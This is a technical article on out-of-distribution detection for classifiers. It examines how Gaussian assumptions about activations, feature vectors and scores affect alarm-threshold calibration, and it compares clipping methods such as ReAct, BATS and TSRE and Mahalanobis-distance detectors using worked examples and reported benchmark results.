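# Parametric score distributions in out-of-distribution detection and their effect on threshold calibration

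## What a score, a threshold and a false alarm are

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of its ten labels to an X-ray, often with high confidence, even though none of them fits. A detector running alongside the classifier should flag the X-ray, so that the system can abstain or pass the case to a person.

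Most detectors work in two steps. They reduce the input to a single number, the anomaly score, and then compare that number with a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of such methods, write the rule as

G(x) = OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, and ID if S(x) < λ,

where S is the score and λ the threshold. A high score therefore marks a suspicious input. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign, so that a high score means "familiar"; multiplying by −1 turns one into the other.

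A common shortcut for setting the threshold λ is to assume that the scores, or the network activations used to compute them, follow a Gaussian (the bell curve) or another named distribution. The operator can then choose an acceptable false alarm rate and calculate λ from a mean and a standard deviation. If the real distribution has a different shape, the actual false alarm rate will differ from the chosen one.

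### A test of the hypothesis "this input is ID"

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, put the decision in the terms of classical statistics. The null hypothesis H₀ is that the input came from the ID distribution. The alternative is only that it came from somewhere else. To flag an input is to reject H₀, and there are two ways to get this wrong: a false alarm (a type I error) flags an ID input, and a missed detection (a type II error) lets an OOD input through. With the sign of the score turned so that high means suspicious, the probability of a false alarm is

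α = P( S(X) ≥ λ | X is ID ).

The application usually determines α, which in turn determines λ. The operator's target α is the nominal rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector actually flags, which can differ from the nominal rate.

The same test has a second form. The p-value of an input with score s is

q(s) = P( S(X) ≥ s | X is ID ),

the share of ID inputs that score at least as high. Flagging every input with q(s) ≤ α amounts to using the threshold λ. If the scores vary continuously, the p-values of ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction α of them falls at or below α, as it should. But this holds only when q comes from the true distribution of ID scores. Someone who computes q from the wrong curve gets p-values that bunch up somewhere, and the fraction below α is then anybody's guess.

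A p-value is also not the probability that the input is ID, which depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% detects 90% of OOD inputs. Over a thousand inputs, it raises about 50 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones. When OOD inputs are this rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether people keep using the detector.

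Nobody can set the rate of missed detections in advance, because the OOD inputs that will turn up are unknown. But ID data alone are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, as *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) points out. There are two ways to get λ from ID data. A parametric threshold uses a distribution fitted to the scores, for example by taking the mean plus three standard deviations. An empirical quantile threshold uses the sorted scores of a calibration set (ID inputs kept out of training for this purpose). For a nominal rate of 5% and 1,000 scores, it lies near the 50th highest score. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses counting, estimating the p-value of a new input as the share of ID scores more extreme than its own. Conformal p-values refine this count to give a finite-sample guarantee.

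### Two standard scores

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers called logits, f₁ to f_K, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the pₖ, as a detector. A low maximum suggests that an input is OOD, so the anomaly score is −maxₖ pₖ. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using pictures of scenes as the OOD inputs. In 95% of random pairs of one CIFAR-10 photograph and one scene, the scene got the higher anomaly score. Yet the classifier's average confidence on those scenes was 72%, and a classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident about random noise. The softmax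 output can therefore rank inputs fairly well even though it is a bad estimate of the probability that the classifier is right.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits and used the energy

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ / T),

where T is a temperature, 1 in the simplest case. High energy means suspicious. At T = 1 the two scores obey a short identity, log maxₖ pₖ = E(x) + maxₖ fₖ, which explains how they differ. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 and leaves the softmax output exactly where it was, so the softmax score discards the overall size of the logits. In one pair of images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, the maximum softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

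Liu and colleagues also plotted the distributions. For ID inputs, the softmax scores form a narrow spike, while the energies form a smoother hump. The spike doesn't harm the ranking of inputs, but it makes a bell curve a poor model for the softmax scores.

### AUROC, FPR95 and a trap in the names

Papers mostly grade detectors by two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input: 50% for guessing, 100% for perfect separation. For FPR95, the evaluator puts the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs and counts the share of OOD inputs that slip through with them. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, write both in terms of the p-values of OOD inputs, provided that those of ID inputs are uniform:

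AUROC = 1 − (mean p-value of OOD inputs),

FPR95 = 1 − (share of OOD inputs with a p-value of at most 0.05).

For example, suppose a detector's ID scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and its OOD scores follow one with mean 10. An ID score then exceeds t with probability e^(−t), and an OOD score does so with probability e^(−t/10). The AUROC is 10/11, or 91%. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is 3.0, and 26% of OOD inputs fall below it, so FPR95 is 26%.

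FPR95 and AUROC can change by very different amounts, or even in opposite directions. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with energy on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, whereas FPR95 describes only one.

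The name FPR95, short for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", is ambiguous because researchers have not agreed on which class is the positive one. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, treats ID as positive, as do Liu and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). A false positive is then an OOD input accepted as ID, which is a missed detection. The results don't include the false-alarm rate because the definition fixes it at 5%.

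*OpenOOD v1.5* switched to OOD as the positive class. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graph data, defines the metric under that choice as the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. This is a false-alarm rate, but its threshold can't be set without OOD data. For the invented detector it is 60%, compared with 26% under the other definition. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two definitions within a paragraph. It declares OOD the positive class but then measures FPR@95 at the point where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified.

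Bomatter and colleagues use "false positive rate" in the statistical sense of type I error, which here means false alarms. A reader who applies that meaning to a table from the first *OpenOOD* will mistake a miss rate for a false-alarm rate. It is safest to keep "FPR95" for the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted, and to call false alarms by that name. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by reporting TPR5, the share of OOD inputs caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which equals 100% minus FPR95 in the older sense. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

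### Good ranking, bad threshold

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the scores rank the inputs, so taking the logarithm of every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, changes neither metric. But it can change where a threshold calculated from the mean and standard deviation falls in that ranking, sometimes by a lot.

An engineer wants the invented detector to have a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.135%, the probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations. The ID scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the engineer sets the threshold at 4. A second engineer applies the same rule to the logarithm of the score. The last row of the table gives the threshold that achieves a rate of 0.135%.

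| How the threshold was set | Threshold on the original scale | False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 SD of the score | 4.0 | 1.8% | 67% | 91% | 26% |
| Mean + 3 SD of the log score | 26.3 | under 1 in 100 billion | 7% | 91% | 26% |
| True quantile of the ID scores | 6.6 | 0.135% | 52% | 91% | 26% |

The first engineer gets about 18,300 false alarms per million ID inputs, nearly fourteen times the intended 1,350. The second gets none, but the detector also catches almost no OOD inputs. This is because the logarithm of an exponential variable has a long tail on the low side, which inflates the standard deviation and pushes the threshold far beyond the ID scores. A benchmark would rate all three detectors as equal.

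FPR95 does involve a threshold, but the evaluator sets it directly from the ID test scores so that 95% of them are accepted, without fitting a curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC partly because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". That is reasonable for comparing scores but not much help to whoever has to run the detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, makes the same criticism, noting that a deployed detector works at a single threshold and every normal score above it is a false alarm.

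### Where the distribution comes in

Detectors assume a distribution in three places. The first is the activation, which is the output of a single neuron. Some methods trim activations before computing a score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes ReAct as truncating activations above a global threshold. Trimming requires an estimate of a neuron's normal range, and the mean plus or minus a few standard deviations is a natural choice if the activation is roughly Gaussian.

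The next level up is the feature vector, which consists of the activations of the network's penultimate layer. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes early methods that assume these vectors follow a mixture of multivariate Gaussians and score an input by its Mahalanobis distance, the squared distance from a class mean scaled by the estimated covariance. The last level is the scores themselves, where a curve can be fitted to calculate λ.

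What goes wrong depends on the place. A poor model of activations or feature vectors goes into S, so it can put inputs in the wrong order. AUROC will show the damage, and moving the threshold cannot undo it, although an empirical quantile would still deliver the right false-alarm rate. A poor model of the scores goes into λ alone. The order stays intact and the false-alarm rate is off, as with the two engineers. (A Gaussian model of feature vectors can do both kinds of harm, because it also implies a distribution for the distance and hence a threshold.)

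Lee and colleagues illustrate the first kind of damage with a toy example, in which a detector judges objects inside boxes. ID distances are around 10 for small boxes and around 0 for large ones, and within each size, OOD objects lie 2 units farther out. Comparing every box with one pooled ID distribution yields an AUROC of 71%, while comparing each box only with others of its size yields 92%. Both methods can accept 95% of ID boxes overall.

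### Skewness, heavy tails and QQ plots

Real distributions can depart from the Gaussian by being lopsided. Skewness measures this as the third standardized moment,

skewness = E[ ((X − μ) / σ)³ ],

with μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. A symmetric distribution such as the Gaussian has skewness 0. Take five scores: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation 2, the cubed deviations average 12, and dividing by 2³ gives a skewness of 1.5. The exponential distribution has skewness 2, and it was this long right tail that produced 1.8% false alarms where the Gaussian formula promised 0.135%.

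A symmetric distribution can also differ from a Gaussian in its tails. In a heavy tail, extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian of the same variance. A standard example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped. A value drawn from it exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations with probability 0.69%, five times the Gaussian figure. At six standard deviations, the probability is about one in a thousand, compared with one in a billion for the Gaussian.

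Closer to the middle of the same t distribution, the error changes direction. The Gaussian threshold for a nominal 5% flags only 3.3% of inputs, so someone checking at 5% would think the threshold somewhat cautious. For the exponential distribution, the same nominal rate gives 7.1%, which many users would tolerate. In both cases the problem gets worse as the nominal rate shrinks.

A quantile-quantile (QQ) plot shows such departures at a glance. As NIST's *Quantile-Quantile Plot* explains, it sets the quantiles of one dataset against those of another, the 30% quantile being the value with 30% of the points below it. The second set can be a theoretical distribution. If the two distributions agree, the points lie along the 45-degree line. If they differ only in location or scale, the points still lie on a straight line, as the documentation of the statistics software SAS notes, and its slope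 and intercept estimate the scale and the location. Bends are what reveal a wrong shape. Here are four points from the plot of the exponential scores against a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation:

| Quantile | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.64 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 2.64 | 3.00 |
| 99.9% | 4.09 | 6.91 |

With the exponential values on the vertical axis, the points start above the 45-degree line, dip below it in the middle and rise far above it on the right. Points from a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution would fall below the line on the left and rise above it on the right. The right-hand end matters most for a threshold, but it contains few data points. Of 1,000 calibration scores, about one lies beyond the 99.9% quantile.

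## Models of single activations: clipping to a typical range

Clipping methods work on single neurons (called channels in this literature) in the penultimate layer. They move every value outside a channel's typical range to the nearest edge of that range, then compute an ordinary score, usually the energy.

### How a large activation passes for confidence

A classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the feature vector h, fₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖhᵢ + bₖ. Suppose one channel has a weight of 0.5 for the class "daisy" and its activation jumps from 1 to 9. The daisy logit then rises by 4. If that logit already dominates the others, the energy falls by almost 4, which makes the input look far more familiar. This drop is about as large as the energy gap between the CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number in Liu and colleagues' example.

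In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found such jumps in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The average activation was nearly the same in every channel for ImageNet photographs, but it varied widely for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, with sharp spikes in some channels.

Sun and colleagues trace the spikes to batch normalization. This step subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation, both measured on the training data, then applies a learned scale and shift. If the ID values have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, a raw value of 6 is eight standard deviations above the mean. As a check, Sun and colleagues re-estimated the mean and variance on a batch of OOD images. The spikes disappeared, and AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59% on iNaturalist and from 85.99% to 91.43% on images of textures. This test favors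 detection because it normalizes OOD inputs differently from ID inputs, which requires knowing in advance which inputs are OOD. Batch normalization also can't be the only cause, since networks with other kinds of normalization show similarly erratic activations.

OOD inputs do not always produce large activations. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted each input's activations by size and averaged them across inputs at each rank. The largest activations of OOD inputs were higher than those of ID inputs when the ID data was ImageNet, but lower when it was CIFAR-10, where an upper cap therefore has much less to remove.

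### ReAct: one cap for every channel

ReAct replaces each activation by

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c),

with the same cap c for all channels. Sun and colleagues set c at a percentile of the ID activations. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they report these results, averaged over four sources of OOD images (iNaturalist, the scene collections SUN and Places, and Textures). FPR95 again measures missed OOD inputs.

| Percentile | Cap c | Average FPR95 | ID classification accuracy |
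|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | ∞ | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 67.14% |

Only a fairly narrow range of caps is useful. A cap at the 65th percentile is worse than none, because it also clips the activations that make ID inputs recognisable. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of pure noise in place of OOD inputs. The system can avoid the loss of accuracy by classifying accepted inputs with the original activations.

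### The distributions behind ReAct

To explain why the cap helps, Sun and colleagues model an ID activation as a rectified Gaussian, max(0, X) with X drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The rectification reflects the ReLU, the step in the network that sets negative values to zero. For a positive cap, the average loss is

E[h − h̄] = σ·φ((c−μ)/σ) − (c−μ)·[1 − Φ((c−μ)/σ)],

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution function.

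Their model for OOD activations has two stages. Each channel first gets its own centre from a positively skewed distribution, and the activation then varies around that centre. Pooled over channels, the result is skewed too, and they approximate it before rectification with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution. This consists of two half-bells joined at the peak μ, with width σ(1+ε) on the left and σ(1−ε) on the right. A negative ε gives a longer right tail. Writing t = 1−ε, the average loss becomes

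E[h − h̄] = t²σ·φ((c−μ)/(tσ)) − t(c−μ)·[1 − Φ((c−μ)/(tσ))].

Setting ε = 0 recovers the ID formula. If σ is 0.5 and μ and c take the values Sun and colleagues plot (μ = 0.5, c = 1), clipping lowers an ID activation by 0.042 on average. With ε = −0.4, it lowers an OOD activation by 0.137 on average, over three times as much. Extra spread has a similar effect even without skewness. Doubling σ at ε = 0 raises the average reduction from 0.042 to 0.198.

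The last step is from activations to logits. If a class's weights have a positive sum, a larger average drop in the activations produces a larger average drop in its logit, so OOD inputs lose more confidence than ID inputs. As Sun and colleagues say, adding a constant to all the weights can guarantee a positive sum without changing the softmax probabilities, but it also adds a multiple of Σᵢhᵢ to every logit and so changes the energy. They note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that their experiments don't impose it.

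The argument concerns only averages, and much of its conclusion follows from assuming that both distributions peak at the same μ. This gives the skewed distribution a higher mean, 0.82 against 0.54 after rectification. The CIFAR-10 profiles of Guglielmo and Masana don't fit this model, since their OOD peaks are lower.

The caps in the table also allow a rough check of the ID model. Above zero, a rectified Gaussian has the same quantiles as the Gaussian it came from. A Gaussian that matches the 65th and 80th percentiles, 0.50 and 0.72, would put the 95th at 1.11 and the 99th at 1.44, but the actual values are 1.50 and 2.25. An exponential distribution with mean 0.45 is much closer, at 1.35 and 2.07. So the pooled ID activations have a much longer right tail than the rectified Gaussian assumed in the theory. This doesn't affect ReAct, because c comes from counting activations and not from the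 rectified Gaussian.

### BATS: mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, start from a different idea. A classifier rarely sees extreme activations during training, so it handles them badly, whichever kind of input they come from. Their method, BATS, therefore clips each channel at both ends, to

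[μᵢ − wσᵢ, μᵢ + wσᵢ].

(The BATS paper uses λ for the width w, but λ already stands for the alarm threshold here.) BATS clips activations between batch normalization and the ReLU. The network already stores a mean and a standard deviation for each channel at that point, so BATS needs no data to set its limits.

The Gaussian enters explicitly in the analysis of w. If a channel is Gaussian, clipping leaves a fraction

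C(w) = erf(w/√2) − √(2/π)·w·e^(−w²/2) + w²·[1 − erf(w/√2)]

of its variance, where erf(w/√2) is the share of values inside the interval. Clipping also shifts the mean. When the lower limit is below zero, the ReLU overrides it, and the mean after the ReLU falls by σ[φ(w) − w(1−Φ(w))]. This is ReAct's ID formula with c = μ + wσ. Zhu and colleagues describe the choice of w as a trade-off between lower variance and this bias.

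BATS uses w = 1.25 for ResNet-50, which clips 21% of the values in a Gaussian channel and leaves 66% of its variance. For the smaller MobileNet-V2, it uses w = 0.4, which leaves only 31% of the values unclipped and 13% of the variance. Evidently w is a tuning parameter and isn't chosen to give a particular coverage. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, FPR95 rose from 15.18% without clipping to 17.75% at w = 3. At w = 8 it was 15.10%, about the same as without clipping.

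Zhu and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with histograms of four randomly chosen channels, and say that batch normalization is meant to make the features Gaussian. But subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation leaves the skewness unchanged. Their histograms also show values before the ReLU, and a channel that looks symmetric there can be skewed afterwards. For example, a Gaussian centred on zero has skewness 0 before the ReLU and 1.64 after it.

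### LAPS and TSRE: a different interval for each channel

A fixed w gives every Gaussian channel the same coverage. He, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Channel-Aware Typical Features for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that some channels then lose too many typical values while others keep too many abnormal ones. Their method, LAPS, compares each channel's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ with the averages over all channels, μ̄ and σ̄, and uses separate widths above and below the mean:

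w_upper = w + m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ),

w_lower = w − m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ).

When m and n are positive, the interval for a channel with a low mean extends further above the mean and less far below it. LAPS can therefore produce an asymmetric interval, although it doesn't measure how asymmetric the channel's activations are.

Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, do measure it. They first average the activations of each class to get C class averages, h_k^c for channel k and class c. These determine a new width,

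wₖ = w + ω·Dₖ·(μ̄ − μₖ + σ̄ − σₖ) + Aₖ,

where ω is a constant, Aₖ is the channel's average absolute activation (set to zero for the least active channels) and Dₖ rates how well the channel separates the classes. They take Dₖ from Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminability-Driven Channel Selection for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who combine the similarity of the class averages with their variance. The similarity term is odd: it is a cosine, and the cosine between two single positive numbers is always 1.

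TSRE then computes the skewness of the class averages,

sₖ = (1/C)·Σ_c [(h_k^c − μₖ)/σₖ]³,

and subtracts it from both limits:

[μₖ − wₖσₖ − sₖ, μₖ + wₖσₖ − sₖ].

In a right-skewed channel most values lie below the mean, so Gao and colleagues move the interval down towards them.

### One skewed channel, three intervals

In this example, a channel's ID activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and hence standard deviation 1 and skewness 2. BATS and TSRE both use a width of 2, and TSRE uses the exact skewness, to isolate the effect of the shift. If the activations were Gaussian, 2.3% of them would lie beyond each limit. The last row sets the limits at the exponential distribution's 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles.

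| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | ID activations clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATS: mean ± 2 SD | −1 | 3 | 5.0% |
| TSRE: the same, minus the skewness | −3 | 1 | 36.8% |
| Percentiles 2.3 to 97.7 | 0.02 | 3.78 | 4.6% |

The lower BATS limit has no effect because no activation is negative, and the upper limit clips twice the intended 2.3% of activations. Correcting this requires raising the upper limit, but TSRE lowers it. Gao and colleagues aim for the region of highest density rather than equal tails, which can justify lowering the upper limit when the interval is narrow. It doesn't here, because the shortest interval with the same coverage as the percentile interval runs from 0 to 3.09.

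The size of the shift is a more basic problem. Skewness is a pure number, whereas the limits are in the units of the activation. Multiply the channel by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, and the classifier behaves exactly as before. The BATS and percentile limits grow tenfold and clip the same inputs. The TSRE limits become −12 and 28, which clip 6.1% instead of 36.8%. With a mean of 0.45, as in the exponential that fitted the ResNet-50 percentiles, the limits are −2.45 and −0.65. Every activation then lies above the interval, and the channel outputs −0.65 for every input. (In practice the width also varies by channel, which may soften this or make it worse.)

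The skewness of class averages can also differ greatly from that of the inputs. If every class has the same exponential distribution, the inputs have skewness 2, but the class averages are all about equal and their skewness reflects only sampling noise. A channel that responds to one of 1,000 classes and equally little to the rest has a class-average skewness of about 32. Subtracting 32 would switch off almost any channel. That might improve detection, because Yuan and colleagues found that discarding some channels does. An improvement from the skewness step therefore doesn't show that the step corrected a wrong Gaussian assumption.

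### How much the refinements gain

Gao and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with the same four OOD sources as Sun and colleagues. All rows use the energy score.

| Method | FPR95, MobileNet-V2 | AUROC, MobileNet-V2 | FPR95, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no clipping | 62.39% | 84.91% | 58.41% |
| ReAct | 50.18% | 88.80% | 32.68% |
| BATS | 53.11% | 87.94% | 30.16% |
| LAPS | 34.99% | 92.03% | 23.68% |
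| TSRE without the skewness step | 32.35% | 92.88% | – |
| TSRE | 27.60% | 93.97% | 20.85% |

Letting the width of the clipping range vary by channel gives the biggest improvement between clipping methods, lowering FPR95 on MobileNet-V2 from 53.11% to 34.99%. The skewness step lowers FPR95 by 4.75 points, and removing the class-separation term raises it by 6.16 points.

The order of ReAct and BATS depends partly on who ran the test. BATS beats ReAct on ResNet-50 in both papers, with 27.11% against 32.22% in the original one (lower is better). On MobileNet-V2, Gao and colleagues put BATS behind ReAct, but Zhu and colleagues had it ahead, with 41.09% against 46.70%. The two papers' figures for BATS on this network differ by 12 points. Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smoother function and tuned w separately for each network, and choices like these may explain the gap. The skewness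 step's gain is only 4.75 points between two variants in a single paper, so it would be rash to read much into it.

Gao and colleagues motivate their method by saying that existing clipping methods commonly assume Gaussian activations. This is wrong for ReAct, which uses a percentile and mentions the Gaussian only in its explanation. Yuan and colleagues recognise this when they contrast ReAct's percentile with the channel-by-channel Gaussians of BATS. The claim is partly right for BATS and LAPS. Skewed channels also have a mean and a standard deviation, and tuning w can make up for wrong coverage on average, but it can't give a skewed channel the right balance between its two ends. The TSRE experiments don't include the natural test, which would compare BATS with a percentile interval that has the same coverage in each channel.

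Guglielmo and Masana tested several methods on eight combinations of dataset and network. ReAct, which clips activations at a percentile, improved the energy score's AUROC in seven of them. On the eighth, CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 90.00% to 89.31%. They also tested SCALE, which multiplies an input's activations by a factor instead of clipping them. Its theory models activations as rectified Gaussians and requires the ratio of mean to standard deviation to be higher for ID than for OOD activations. That condition failed in three of four standard setups. SCALE was still the best method on ResNet-50, but it did worse than plain energy in four of the eight combinations. Three of those four used newer networks without a ReLU at the penultimate layer, so their activations there can be negative. ReAct raised AUROC by 7 to 9 points on the same three.

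All these tests use image classifiers. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials. A Mahalanobis detector had a mean AUROC of 51.3%, and 51.2% when combined with ReAct, both close to guessing. Even classifiers trained on labelled ID and OOD examples reached only 54%, so there was often little signal for clipping to strengthen.

### The clipping limit is not the alarm threshold

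The clipping limit changes the score by cutting off large activations inside the network, while the detector compares the finished score with the alarm threshold λ to determine whether to flag the input. Authors often present both as thresholds, but the Gaussian assumption in BATS affects only the clipping limit.

Sun and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both set the alarm threshold so that a high share of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes. At 95%, the false-alarm rate is 5% with or without clipping, so the fall from 62.39% to 27.60% comes entirely from better ranking.

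Editing a network's activations changes its score distribution, so the alarm threshold has to be recalibrated. Guglielmo and Masana propose a method related to clipping that replaces an input's largest activation with the average largest activation of ID inputs, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, this changed the mean energy of ID inputs from −13.99 to −13.34 and reduced the standard deviation from 4.57 to 1.98. A threshold set at the mean plus two standard deviations would therefore move from −4.85 to −9.38. After the change, the energies of OOD inputs averaged −9.73, with a typical standard deviation of 1.58, so a detector still using −4.85 would flag hardly any of them.

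## Gaussian models of feature vectors and the chi-squared threshold

A Mahalanobis detector fits Gaussians to whole feature vectors, whereas clipping treats each channel separately. The detector scores an input by its distance from the nearest Gaussian. The Gaussians also imply a distribution for that distance, so a threshold can be chosen without a calibration set.

### The Mahalanobis detector

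*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for classifiers that are already trained. Here z is the feature vector of an input, d is its dimension, N is the number of training inputs and N_k is the number in class k. The detector takes four steps.

1. Average the training vectors of each class: μ_k = (1/N_k)·Σ zᵢ, summed over class k.
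2. Pool the deviations from these averages into one covariance matrix for all K classes: Σ = (1/N)·Σ_k Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ_k)(zᵢ − μ_k)ᵀ.
3. Compute the distance of a new vector from every class: D_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).
4. Use the smallest distance, min_k D_k(z), as the anomaly score.

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the usual spread in its direction. A deviation of 4 adds 4 to the distance where the standard deviation is 2, and 64 where it is 0.5. The classes share one covariance matrix because, with 1,024 features, it has 524,800 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred images of one class.

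Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by connecting it to the softmax. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same in every class's log-density and cancels when the classes are compared. The remaining terms are linear in z, so the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_k. They conclude that the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians.

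The converse does not hold, because non-Gaussian features can also give a softmax. Suppose a single feature follows an exponential distribution with rate r_k in class k. Its log-density, log r_k − r_k·z, is also linear in z, so the class posterior is again a softmax. More generally, the class densities can share any factor h(z), since it cancels in the posterior. A softmax classifier's good performance is therefore little evidence about the shape of its feature distribution.

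As empirical support, Lee and colleagues showed that assigning test images to the nearest class mean matched the accuracy of the softmax. That tests the borders between classes, but not the outer edge of each class, which determines the false-alarm threshold. Their detection results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs, were as follows.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
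| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN, an improved softmax score | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With input pre-processing | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With pre-processing and several layers | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the two additions. Pre-processing changes each image slightly to reduce its distance, and the last version takes a weighted sum of distances from several layers, with fitted weights. Both change the distribution of the score, so the chi-squared threshold derived below applies only to the plain distance.

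Morteza and Li (2021) point out in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* that the density of a Gaussian mixture sums the contributions of all classes, whereas the smallest distance uses only the nearest class. Their score, GEM, is log Σ_k exp(−D_k/2). It exceeds −min_k D_k/2 by at most log K, which is 4.6 for 100 classes. Distances computed from long feature vectors vary by tens, so the difference rarely changes the ranking. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, FPR95 was 57.03% for GEM and 57.01% for the plain distance.

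### The relative score

The plain Mahalanobis distance does poorly when OOD inputs resemble the ID data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined this with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, splitting the distance into one term per eigenvector of the covariance. OOD images lay farther out than ID images in the 120 directions of largest variance, but not in the rest. The remaining directions still enter the sum, and under the Gaussian model each adds 2 to its variance, so several hundred of them can hide this difference.

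Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the training vectors regardless of class, and to subtract the distance D₀ from it:

R(z) = min_k [ D_k(z) − D₀(z) ].

This is a log-likelihood ratio in disguise, since

log [ N(z; μ_k, Σ) / N(z; μ₀, Σ₀) ] = −½·[D_k(z) − D₀(z)] + ½·log( |Σ₀| / |Σ| ),

where N(z; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density and the last term is the same for every input. A high R means that even the best class explains the vector poorly compared with the background.

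The overall covariance Σ₀ equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means, and K class means vary along at most K − 1 directions. After rescaling the features so that Σ is the identity, D_k and D₀ have identical terms in all other directions, and these cancel in the subtraction. For CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the relative score therefore uses at most 9 directions, however long the feature vector is. An OOD input that is unusual only in the other directions gets no higher score.

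Ren and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| ID and OOD data, network | Plain | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Known and new bacterial genomes, trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Known and new user requests, pre-trained BERT | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
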